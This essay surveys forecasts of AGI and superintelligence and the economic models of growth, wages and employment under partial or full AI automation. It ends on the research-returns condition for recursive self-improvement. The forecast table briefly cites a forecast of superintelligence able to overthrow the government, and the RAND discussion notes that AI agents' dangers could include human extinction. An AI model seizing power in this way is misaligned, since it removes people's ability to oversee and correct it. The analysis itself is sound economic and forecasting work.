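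John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks AI may surpass top experts at all cognitive work that people can do on a computer in only three to four years. Zhang reported this in September 2026 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), which covers a discussion among three AI researchers. The three also expected AI to be able to do general white-collar work within one to two years. One of them, Beren Millidge, gave one reason why an intelligence explosion might not have happened even by 2036: AI could excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world.

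| Target | Forecaster | Forecast made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| FAOL: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| AGI for non-physical work, as judged by the panel | Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2026 | 80% by 2100; median 2050 if so |
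| The same | Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | 2026 | 80% by 2100; median 2047 if so |
| AGI by Metaculus's tests | Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | Median about 2033 |
| Full automation | Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Median 2040 |
| TAI | Cotra, in Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Median 2040 |
| AI at least as important as agriculture | Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2026 | 35% by 2040 |
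| AI better than top experts at all computer-based cognitive work | Schulman, in Zhang | September 2026 | About 2029–2030 |
| Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any expert | Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| The same | Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Superintelligence through recursive self-improvement | Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 |
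| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Christiano, in Patel | November 2026 | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

The table seems to put superintelligence before AGI, which makes little sense because an AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything could also do their office work. The order probably reflects who makes each forecast. Surveys about AGI include hundreds or thousands of people, many of whom think it is far away, whereas most people who publish a date for superintelligence expect it soon.

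Comparing one group's dates for two thresholds is more informative. The researchers in Zhang's report expected about two or three years between AI that can do general white-collar work and AI that surpasses top experts. Grace and colleagues' median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years after HLMI. Belief in fast recursive improvement would explain both the early dates and the short gap, because faster improvement would bring each threshold sooner and shorten the time between them. People who expect the thresholds to coincide therefore probably also expect them soon.

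## Growth, wages and the labour share if machines can do all work

Whether AGI would soon lead to TAI depends partly on economics. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2026), Trammell and Korinek work out what would happen to output, wages and the labour share if machines could do all the work of producing goods and services. Their model of production predicts growth even if AI doesn't speed up research, though automated research would add to that growth.

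### Machines that build machines

Until now, extra machines have added less and less output because they have needed people to work with them. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them.

Full automation removes this limit. In the simplest version of the model, machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

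K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine produces A units a year and each worker produces B. If one unit of output can become one new machine, each machine produces enough in a year to make A new machines. The thousandth machine adds as much output as the first, because it doesn't need a worker.

How fast such an economy grows depends on how much of its output it turns into new machines and how quickly the old ones wear out. Once workers produce only a small part of output, the growth rate is

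growth = sA − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses this rule to describe growth under full automation. The number of workers doesn't appear in it, so growth no longer has to wait for them.

Suppose an economy has 200 machines that each produce half a unit a year, and 100 workers who each produce one unit. People invest 30% of output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. In the first year, output is 200 units, so people build 60 machines while 10 wear out, leaving 250.

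| Year | Machines | Output | Growth over the next year | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 250 | 225 | 12.2% | 44% |
| 5 | 505 | 353 | 11.4% | 28% |
| 10 | 997 | 598 | 10.8% | 17% |
| 20 | 3,064 | 1,632 | 10.3% | 6% |
| 30 | 8,425 | 4,312 | 10.1% | 2% |

Growth settles at 10% (30% of one half, minus 5%). It starts a little higher because workers' output pays for many of the early machines. The labour share heads towards zero even though nobody takes a pay cut, because workers together still earn 100 units a year while total income grows.

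If the machines also improve, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is explosive growth in the strict sense. If A, the output per machine, increases by 2% a year, it doubles from half a unit to a whole unit in 35 years, and long-run growth rises from 12% to 27%.

In this model the interest rate equals A, so better machines raise the return on saving. Trammell and Korinek find that even people this rich would save enough for growth to keep accelerating, unless they became ever less willing to give up spending now for more later as they got richer. The level of saving is harder to predict. People who live off capital currently save a larger share of their income than people who live off wages, so moving income from workers to owners could raise saving. Saving could also fall if most of the owners are retired people who want to spend their money soon.

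Growth can be fast without the labour share falling to zero. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer services still need both people and machines, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If capital receives one third of the income from those services and the stock of machines grows by 15% a year, consumption grows by 5% a year and workers keep the other two thirds. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly one. With a higher elasticity, the labour share falls, and with a lower one, a shortage of workers limits consumption.

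### Three possible outcomes for wages

Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. When the share collapses and output soars, pay could move either way.

**Wages stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes for workers.** Each worker earns B, as in the example, because no firm will pay a person more than machines would cost for the same work. Pay rises only as fast as workers' own productivity.

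**Wages rise if machines are imperfect substitutes for people.** When the elasticity of substitution between them is above one but finite, machines still complement people a little, so a huge supply of machines makes people's work more valuable. If the number of workers and their technology are fixed, wages grow at roughly the growth rate of output divided by the elasticity. With output growing by 10% a year, wages grow by about 5% a year if the elasticity is 2 and about 1% if it is 10.

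Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages are unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those whose skills are most like the newcomers' may lose.

**Wages can fall when robots take equipment away from workers.** Suppose investors can put their money into robots that produce things alone or into equipment that people use, such as tractors. When robots improve, investors move money out of tractors until the remaining tractors earn as much as robots do. Each farmer then has less equipment, produces less and earns less. In this version of the model, wages rise only if

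g_B > α/(1 − α) × g_A

where g_B is the rate at which workers' technology improves, g_A is the rate at which robots improve, and α is equipment's share of income in the part of the economy that employs people. If that share is one third, workers' technology has to improve more than half as fast as robots do. If it kept improving at its historical rate of about 2% a year, robots that got better by 10% a year would push wages down by nearly 3% a year.

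| Assumptions | Wages after 20 years (were 100) |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes; workers' technology doesn't improve | 100 |
| Elasticity of 10; output grows 10% a year | 121 |
| Elasticity of 2; output grows 10% a year | 259 |
| Equipment moves to robots, which improve 10% a year; workers' technology improves 2% a year | 57 |

Output grows and the labour share falls in all four cases, so a government could not use either number to tell whether workers were getting richer. The labour share has already fallen by a smaller amount in the United States, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that more automation would lower the share again but raise average wages, though pay in some sectors could still fall.

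Economists disagree about which outcome is most likely. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and machines reach it. When Korinek and Suh fitted a model of this kind to economic data, wages in the model rose at first and then fell to a low level. Trammell and Korinek think the initial rise is robust but the final level is not, because several versions of the model fit today's economy equally well and give different wages after full automation.

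They also point out that being replaced needn't make something worthless. Cars took over most of the work of horses, and motorboats most of the work of sailing boats, but total spending on horses and sailing boats has not fallen close to zero. People might still pay for human childcare, sport, art or religious services. This is a reason to doubt that machines will be perfect substitutes for people in everything, but it doesn't show how many people could make a living from such work.

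### Adding land

In slides from 2026, Korinek divides economic history by what was scarce. Before industrialisation, land limited output, and the population could grow to supply more labour. In the industrial age, labour became the bottleneck. If AI makes labour something that factories can produce, land and other natural resources could become the bottleneck again.

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource, which they call land, by writing output as

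Y = A × F(K, L)^a × W^(1 − a)

Here A is the general level of technology, F combines machines and workers, W is the amount of land, and a is the share of income that goes to everything except land. The long-run growth rate follows in three steps:

1. Land doesn't grow. After full automation workers matter less and less, so F grows as fast as the stock of machines. Output growth is therefore technology growth plus a times the growth of machines, or g_Y = g_A + a × g_K.
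2. If people invest a constant share of output, machines eventually grow as fast as output, so g_K = g_Y.
3. Substituting gives g_Y = g_A + a × g_Y, and therefore **g_Y = g_A / (1 − a)**.

If technology improves by 1% a year and capital, with a one-third share of income, is the only input that can accumulate, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines can also replace workers and land's share is 5%, the share of inputs that can accumulate, a, is 0.95 and output grows by 20% a year. Growth is faster with the same technological progress because extra output is invested in machines that replace workers as well as old machines, so each improvement feeds back into output far more strongly.

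The growth rate is very sensitive to land's share. It would be 10% a year with a share of 10%, and 100% with a share of 1%. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that natural resources now earn less than 5% of income and that this share isn't noticeably rising. They don't expect energy to run short soon either, since human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface.

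Growth would also approach 20% only in the very long run. If land had a 5% share in the first example's economy and technology improved by 1% a year, growth would be about 10.5% once workers' contribution had become small. It would take another 50 years to reach 14% and a century to reach 16%. For planning a few decades ahead, the earlier rule about investment and machine productivity matters more than the formula for land.

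The formula assumes that land's share stays constant however many machines there are. If machines can't easily make up for a shortage of land or energy, that resource's share rises towards 100% and the resource eventually limits output. Studies often find that other inputs substitute poorly for energy over short periods and better over longer ones. A fast-growing economy might therefore run into temporary shortages that the model leaves out.

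Limited land is a bigger problem for wages than for growth. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and all technical progress goes into machines, wages fall towards zero because each worker has to share the land with more and more machines. If progress instead helps workers and machines equally, wages stagnate. If machines are imperfect substitutes and only machines improve, wages rise when the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is below 1/(1 − a), where 1 − a is land's share. This threshold is 20 when land's share is 5%.

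The same kind of threshold appears when the third input is ordinary capital, such as buildings. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity between workers and AI is above one, and raises wages if that elasticity is below 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share. If α is one third, more AI raises wages and lowers the labour share at any elasticity between 1 and 3.

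### Restrepo's more optimistic account of wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing. An economy could have AGI but too few computers to use it widely, so people could still do most of the work. Restrepo distinguishes AGI from transformative AI and from superintelligence, which by his definition must come from AGI improving itself.

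His model separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, which doesn't. As computing becomes abundant, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computers are more useful elsewhere.

Wages in this economy depend on how much computing a worker saves. If replacing an accountant takes computing that costs $50,000 a year, the accountant can't earn more than $50,000. The same limit applies to the remaining human jobs, because firms would automate them if pay rose above the cost of the computing. In the long run, output grows as fast as the supply of computing while wages level off, so the labour share goes to zero, as it does in Trammell and Korinek's model.

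Income from computing could take years to match income from human work. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at 10^15 or more. Eight billion brains would then have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, computing capacity would have to grow by that factor for the two incomes to be equal. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for the last six years, and at that pace an 8,000-fold increase would take about 11 years. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, so some of that growth has already happened.

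In Restrepo's model, total wages can't be lower after AGI than before it. Suppose workers earned 100 units in total before AGI and would earn only 80 afterwards. They could set up a zone without AGI, work as they used to, and produce 100 again. In a competitive economy, employers would therefore have to pay them at least 100.

This argument works only if the workers need nothing but their own skills. If they also need farmland, and robot factories have driven up its rent, they can't recreate their old incomes. Restrepo acknowledges that other scarce resources break the argument. Wages can fall for the same reason in Trammell and Korinek's model when investors move equipment to robots, because workers would have to outbid the robots' owners to get it back. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people also own the land, but those who own no land could still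 be worse off.

In their reply to Restrepo, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object that his result compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers start from a partly automated economy. These workers may lose from further automation even if they are better off than they would have been without any machines.

How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and total wages to rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, each breakthrough can change wages suddenly. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, then lose it all at once when AI can do the last of those tasks.

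### What AGI alone doesn't provide

These models assume that machines can do all work and that using them is profitable. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires AI to do only "most" work, and Google's requires it to do only most cognitive tasks. An AI could meet either definition without producing the growth in the models.

If machines do most work but not all of it, their effect on growth depends on which tasks are left to people. Thompson and colleagues show that output could grow without limit even if AI did only some tasks, as long as the economy could keep growing by expanding those tasks alone. That could be possible if people still performed all the live music, but probably not if they still had to repair every power line. Latham-Proença treats every task as necessary and assumes that growth starts at 2% and reaches 18% under full automation. In his calculations, growth reaches 12.1% if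 machines take over three quarters of the tasks that people still do, and 7.7% if they take over half. Because he chose both endpoints and drew a curve between them, these results illustrate the effect of a bottleneck more than they measure it.

An AI limited to cognitive work could design a factory, but people would still have to mine the metal, pour the concrete and install the machines. Machines can't reproduce themselves until they can do those jobs too. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever hardware physical work requires, so his premise includes this ability.

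The robots also have to be cheap enough. In another version of Trammell and Korinek's model, firms can use capital either as equipment or as robots that do the work of people. If equipment earns one third of income and a robot that replaces one worker costs $1 million, firms start building robots once the economy has $500,000 of capital per worker. Before then, equipment is the better investment. As an economy gets richer, its wages rise, so it eventually crosses this threshold even if robots never get cheaper. A high price can delay full automation but not prevent it, though the delay could be long. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that, for some tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

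**Deployment** also takes time. Latham-Proença assumes that a rich country would need 15 years from the start of the automation wave to feel its full effect on growth. AI research and software could change within a few years, but factories, power supplies and regulations would take about another decade. In his central case, poorer countries would follow ten years later. The 15-year figure is tentative, and users of his calculator can choose anything from 5 to 30 years.

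The last requirement is **saving**. The 18% growth rate comes from Korinek and Suh, whose automated economy produces half a unit of output per unit of capital, loses 10% of its capital each year and invests 56% of its output. If people in the same economy, with equally capable machines, invested only 25%, growth would be 2.5%, which is slower than the world economy grows today.

### RAND's tool and agent worlds

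Sytsma (2025) tries to put numbers on some of these assumptions in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report that compares two extreme scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps human researchers find ideas faster but can't replace any worker. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and the economy can add more agents by buying more computing power.

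Nobody knows how productive or expensive such agents would be, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values. Across these runs, for example, one agent does the work of one to ten people, and the number of agents that a given amount of computing can run varies a thousandfold.

| Scenario | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
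| No further effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

A few runs with enormous growth pull up the 3.55 average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's in 2045. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grew more slowly, because its agents were inefficient and it had too little computing to run many of them. The number of agents per unit of computing affected the results most, followed by investment in computing and the agents' skill at research. AI that can do every job therefore produces very different growth rates depending on how much computing it needs.

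Even the mean of 5.8% is far below Davidson's 30% threshold for TAI, although it is close to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' lower threshold, which is based on productivity. It is also well below Korinek and Suh's 18%, probably in part because Sytsma's economies invest between 0.3% and 10% of output in computing, so many of them accumulate agents slowly.

The gap between the two worlds reflects automated research as well as automated production, since agents in Agent World do both. The model can't predict wages, because it fixes the share of income that goes to ordinary capital and leaves out how people and the owners of AI divide the rest.

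Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe, that displaced workers cause no disruption and that energy doesn't run short, so he presents Agent World as an upper bound. He calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 times annual output in 2025, for a society that strongly dislikes risk, and 2.8 times to make up for the growth it gives up by 2045. He considers this a fairly low threshold, given that the dangers of Agent World could include human extinction.

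## Growth and jobs if AI does part of cognitive work by 2030

Full automation is an extreme case. Over the next few years, AI may take over some desk work and leave most other work to people. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how this would affect the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. The paper's lead author, Anton Korinek, also developed the models of full automation with Trammell and with Suh.

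The paper describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario, each showing what would follow from an assumption about AI. It doesn't assign a probability to any of them. Peter McCrory, a co-author of the paper, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

### An economy made of tasks

In the model, the economy consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or repairing a roof. Either a worker or capital, which includes AI, can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, since reviewing a contract doesn't fix a leaking roof. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

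The model uses the same elasticity for two contracts when AI reviews one and a lawyer reviews the other. This is questionable because clients might be happy to switch to the cheaper review, in which case AI would probably displace lawyers faster than the model implies.

The model divides workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62% of American workers. AI directly affects only this group. It affects everyone else, including electricians and cooks, indirectly through prices, wages and competition from people who change jobs. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out advances in robotics.

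### Why the remaining tasks limit output

A simpler version of the formula, with workers but no capital, shows how the tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks. Let q be the amount of a task that the economy performs, divided by the amount it performed before AI. If all tasks are equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, output is one divided by the average of 1/q. Suppose AI starts doing a share x of the tasks at no cost.

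1. The economy can have as much of those tasks as it likes, so their 1/q falls to zero.
2. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, which are a share 1 − x of the total. Each remaining task now has 1/(1 − x) times as many workers, so its 1/q is 1 − x.
3. The average of 1/q is therefore (1 − x) × (1 − x), and output rises by a factor of **1/(1 − x)²**.

If AI does half the tasks for free, output rises fourfold and no further. The table also shows the result for other elasticities.

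| Share of tasks AI does free | Output at elasticity 0.25 (was 1) | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 22 | 100 | 10,000 |

Automating the last tasks raises output the most. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from 90% to 95% of tasks automated raises output fourfold, as much as automating the first 50% did. If AI did all the work of the cognitive occupations for free and people still did everything else, output would rise about sevenfold, enough to sustain growth of 15% a year for only about 14 years.

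The calculation also depends on people changing jobs. If AI took over half the tasks and the workers who had done them never found other work, output would only double.

This simplification leaves out several things, which don't all push the result in the same direction. One is the cost of AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work and makes that work 2.2 times as productive. The labour-only formula then gives a 23% increase in output, whereas output would double if AI were free. The simplification also leaves out capital, and firms that earn more from AI build more machines. With capital and unemployment included, Korinek and colleagues get an increase of 32%. Finally, the simplification ignores new kinds of human work, which affect how the gains are divided between workers and owners.

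### How tightly tasks limit one another

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call essential tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they have mattered in American economic history. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, so their agreement about bottlenecks isn't independent evidence.

Jones and Tonetti's preliminary estimate is that 87% of total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, even with machines and workers improving at their actual rates. Machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each did, but this would have added little to growth if machines had not also been given more tasks.

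They also find that the switch itself brings almost no gain, because a firm switches when the machine has only just become as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving, which the worker would not have done. AI's effect on productivity could therefore lag well behind its adoption.

The calculation behind the 87% assumes an elasticity below one, so it estimates how much bottlenecks matter if they exist but is not evidence that they do. It also relies on a list of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti compiled this list by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

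Better evidence comes from the elasticity between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because it reflects only the first response rather than both. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. If that is right, the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use between tasks is at the top of the plausible range, and bottlenecks may be tighter than in their scenarios. But Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that some estimates of the task elasticity are above one. In that case there would be no bottleneck, because free output of a few tasks could make up for a shortage of the others.

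Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth with AI automating both production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates weak links with computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, since an AI that was superhuman only at software could still be used to hack the financial system.

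Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists take more seriously than AI researchers do. Forecasts also differ because some expect automation sooner. This is why Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, against 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. Even if both sides used the same formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, someone who expects free AI to do half of all tasks by 2040 should predict a fourfold rise in output, while someone who expects it to do 99% should predict a 10,000-fold rise.

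### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can do or help with 14% of the economy's work, and people use it for a tenth of that, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of all work. The scenarios then assume different values for the start of 2030.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
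| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The scenarios also differ in how hard it is for displaced workers to switch occupations. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers try their own assumptions.

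The effect on total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the labour share multiplied by the share of work done with AI and by the logarithmic productivity gain. For the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. The calculation is the same whether AI works alone or helps a person, but the difference matters mainly for who receives the gain. Automating a task moves its entire wage bill from workers to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers.

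| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
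| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The starting labour share of 60% is a conventional figure, well above the 52.8% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for mid-2026. The changes in the share are therefore more meaningful than its levels.

Wages outside the cognitive occupations rise because physical and personal work has become the bottleneck. An electrician's work is worth more in a richer economy, and displaced office workers can't quickly become electricians. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth from its mid-2026 level. Other workers' gains almost exactly offset cognitive workers' losses, so total labour income is about the same as it would be without AI. Nearly all of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP, roughly the size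 of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income.

Average wages depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, wages end up 10% higher than without AI. If capital is much harder to expand, wages end up 9% lower, because workers have lost tasks and the machines they work with are scarce and expensive. If investors will supply any amount of capital at today's return, wages rise by 30%. AI does the same amount of work and is equally productive in all three cases.

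The model omits recessions, financial crises and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, which would cause further job losses. The last omission probably makes the unemployment figures too low. Faster research adds little to output in any of the scenarios, partly because research in the model doesn't improve AI itself.

The scenarios differ little until the end of 2027, so the small effects of AI on jobs so far are compatible with all of them, including the extreme one.

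### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to see which scenario matches public opinion. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

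About a quarter of adults thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. 52% expected it to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40% said it would never make one.

The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Respondents didn't forecast GDP or unemployment themselves. Korinek and colleagues ran each respondent's answers through the model, and the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. These results come from the 3,259 people who answered every question.

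The conversion from survey answers to inputs is also rough. It treats an AI that masters six of the eight tasks as able to do 71% of cognitive work. But the median respondent in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to do 27% of their own working hours by 2030. Using 27% instead would move the public's expectations towards the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI can do, but they know that work better than they know scientific research or contract law.

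### Whether the extreme scenario is AGI or TAI

Korinek and colleagues write that AI "transforms the economy" in the extreme scenario. The table compares each scenario with three thresholds from other definitions.

| Measure in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% | More than 50% (most work) |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 30% (Davidson) |
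| TFP growth, as a multiple of growth without AI | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3 to 5 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work and 48% of cognitive work, so it has not replaced people in most work. It can do or help with half of all work, just short of "most", and 80% of cognitive work. If AGI depends on what AI *can* do, it might therefore meet Google's definition, which requires AI to do most cognitive tasks. But the 80% includes tasks on which AI only makes a worker faster, which wouldn't count towards AGI.

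The extreme scenario's growth of 15.4% is about half of Davidson's threshold for TAI and below the 20% at the low end of Cotra's range. But the scenario clearly meets the productivity threshold. TFP grows by 7.3% in the year to 2030, compared with 1.0% without AI. That year is exceptional, but TFP growth still averages roughly 4.5% a year from mid-2026. The substantial scenario falls short of the productivity threshold, even though its 5.4% growth would exceed the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom.

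Karnofsky's definition requires a change that rivals the Industrial Revolution. Whether the extreme scenario would meet it depends on what happens after 2030. Growth at this pace couldn't continue for long if AI never learned to do physical work. The scenario doesn't require recursive self-improvement. AI's abilities are inputs to the model, so the results are the same whether human researchers or AI systems developed those abilities.

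### Competence and coordination

These thresholds all depend on how much work AI does or how much the economy produces. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, instead bases its thresholds on how AI changes firms, markets and pay. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, and Alex Imas directs its research on the economics of AGI.

They distinguish *competence*, skill at individual tasks such as coding, from *coordination*, the ability of AI agents to work together. Imas explains in a summary that AI can go beyond minimal AGI by becoming "supercompetent", "supercooperative" or both, and they reserve the term artificial superintelligence for AI that is both. An AI could therefore beat every human specialist without being superintelligent by their definition.

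They use this distinction to explain why AI's rapid progress has barely changed the economy. Most benchmarks compare one AI with one person, whereas markets consist of competing organisations. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) ("Zero layoffs, but experts' pay falls 30% first"), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes an experiment in which 100 people took tests in six areas, including mathematics, science and culture. A person's score in one area hardly predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

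The first result comes from a small sample of 100 people, and it is surprising because psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But the argument depends only on people's strengths differing enough for a team to cover its members' weaknesses. Copies of a single AI model all have the same weaknesses, so adding copies doesn't cover them. 新智元 reports that in the economic model, the best size for an all-AI firm is only about seven copies.

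Economists since Ronald Coase have explained the size of firms partly by the cost of organising people inside them, which limits how large a firm can grow. If AI agents could cooperate at almost no cost, a firm could keep growing without becoming harder to manage, and one giant AI firm might take over a whole market. Greater competence alone would not have this effect, so a forecast based on coding or mathematics scores could miss the change that matters most for market structure.

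### Why pay might fall before jobs disappear

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. According to 新智元, specialists' pay in the model drops once AI matches the average person, even if firms lay nobody off. When AI surpasses every human expert at individual skills, top programmers earn a fraction of their former pay, and the highest earners are coordinators, including people who did worst on the individual tests.

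AI can lower pay without causing layoffs. Suppose a tax specialist's work is worth $150,000 a year to a firm. An AI of average skill could do work worth $100,000 and would cost $10,000 to run, a net gain of $90,000 for the firm. The specialist is still better than the AI, but is worth employing only at a salary below $60,000. Competing firms can buy the same AI, so none of them will offer more. If the specialist has no better option outside tax work, they could keep the job at much lower pay.

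Whether wages or jobs change first depends on how easily employers can cut pay. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust immediately, they end up 42% lower than without AI, and unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6%. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 3% higher and unemployment reaches 24%. In the substantial scenario, which assumes an intermediate speed, cognitive wages are almost unchanged by 2030, while cognitive employment is down 3.9%. Jobs change before wages there, the opposite of what Imas expects.

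Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, but they can easily offer new recruits less. If Imas is right, starting salaries in occupations that use AI heavily should be among the first to fall. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting salaries so far as mixed.

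## Growth if AI automates AI research

Korinek and colleagues choose AI's abilities as inputs to their scenarios. If AI does AI research, its abilities depend instead on how well earlier AI did that research. Good expected this process to become an intelligence explosion, and a standard economic model of research shows what conditions that would require.

### When improvement speeds up

Let A be the quality of AI software, where doubling A halves the computing that a given task needs. The growth rate of A, or the pace of progress, is

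pace = c × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

If research effort stays the same, the pace falls as A rises, so human researchers can keep progress steady only if their numbers or resources keep growing. With AI researchers, better software itself adds to the numbers. A laboratory that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

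pace = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists call the ratio **r = λ/β** the returns to research effort, and often write the condition for continued acceleration as r > 1.

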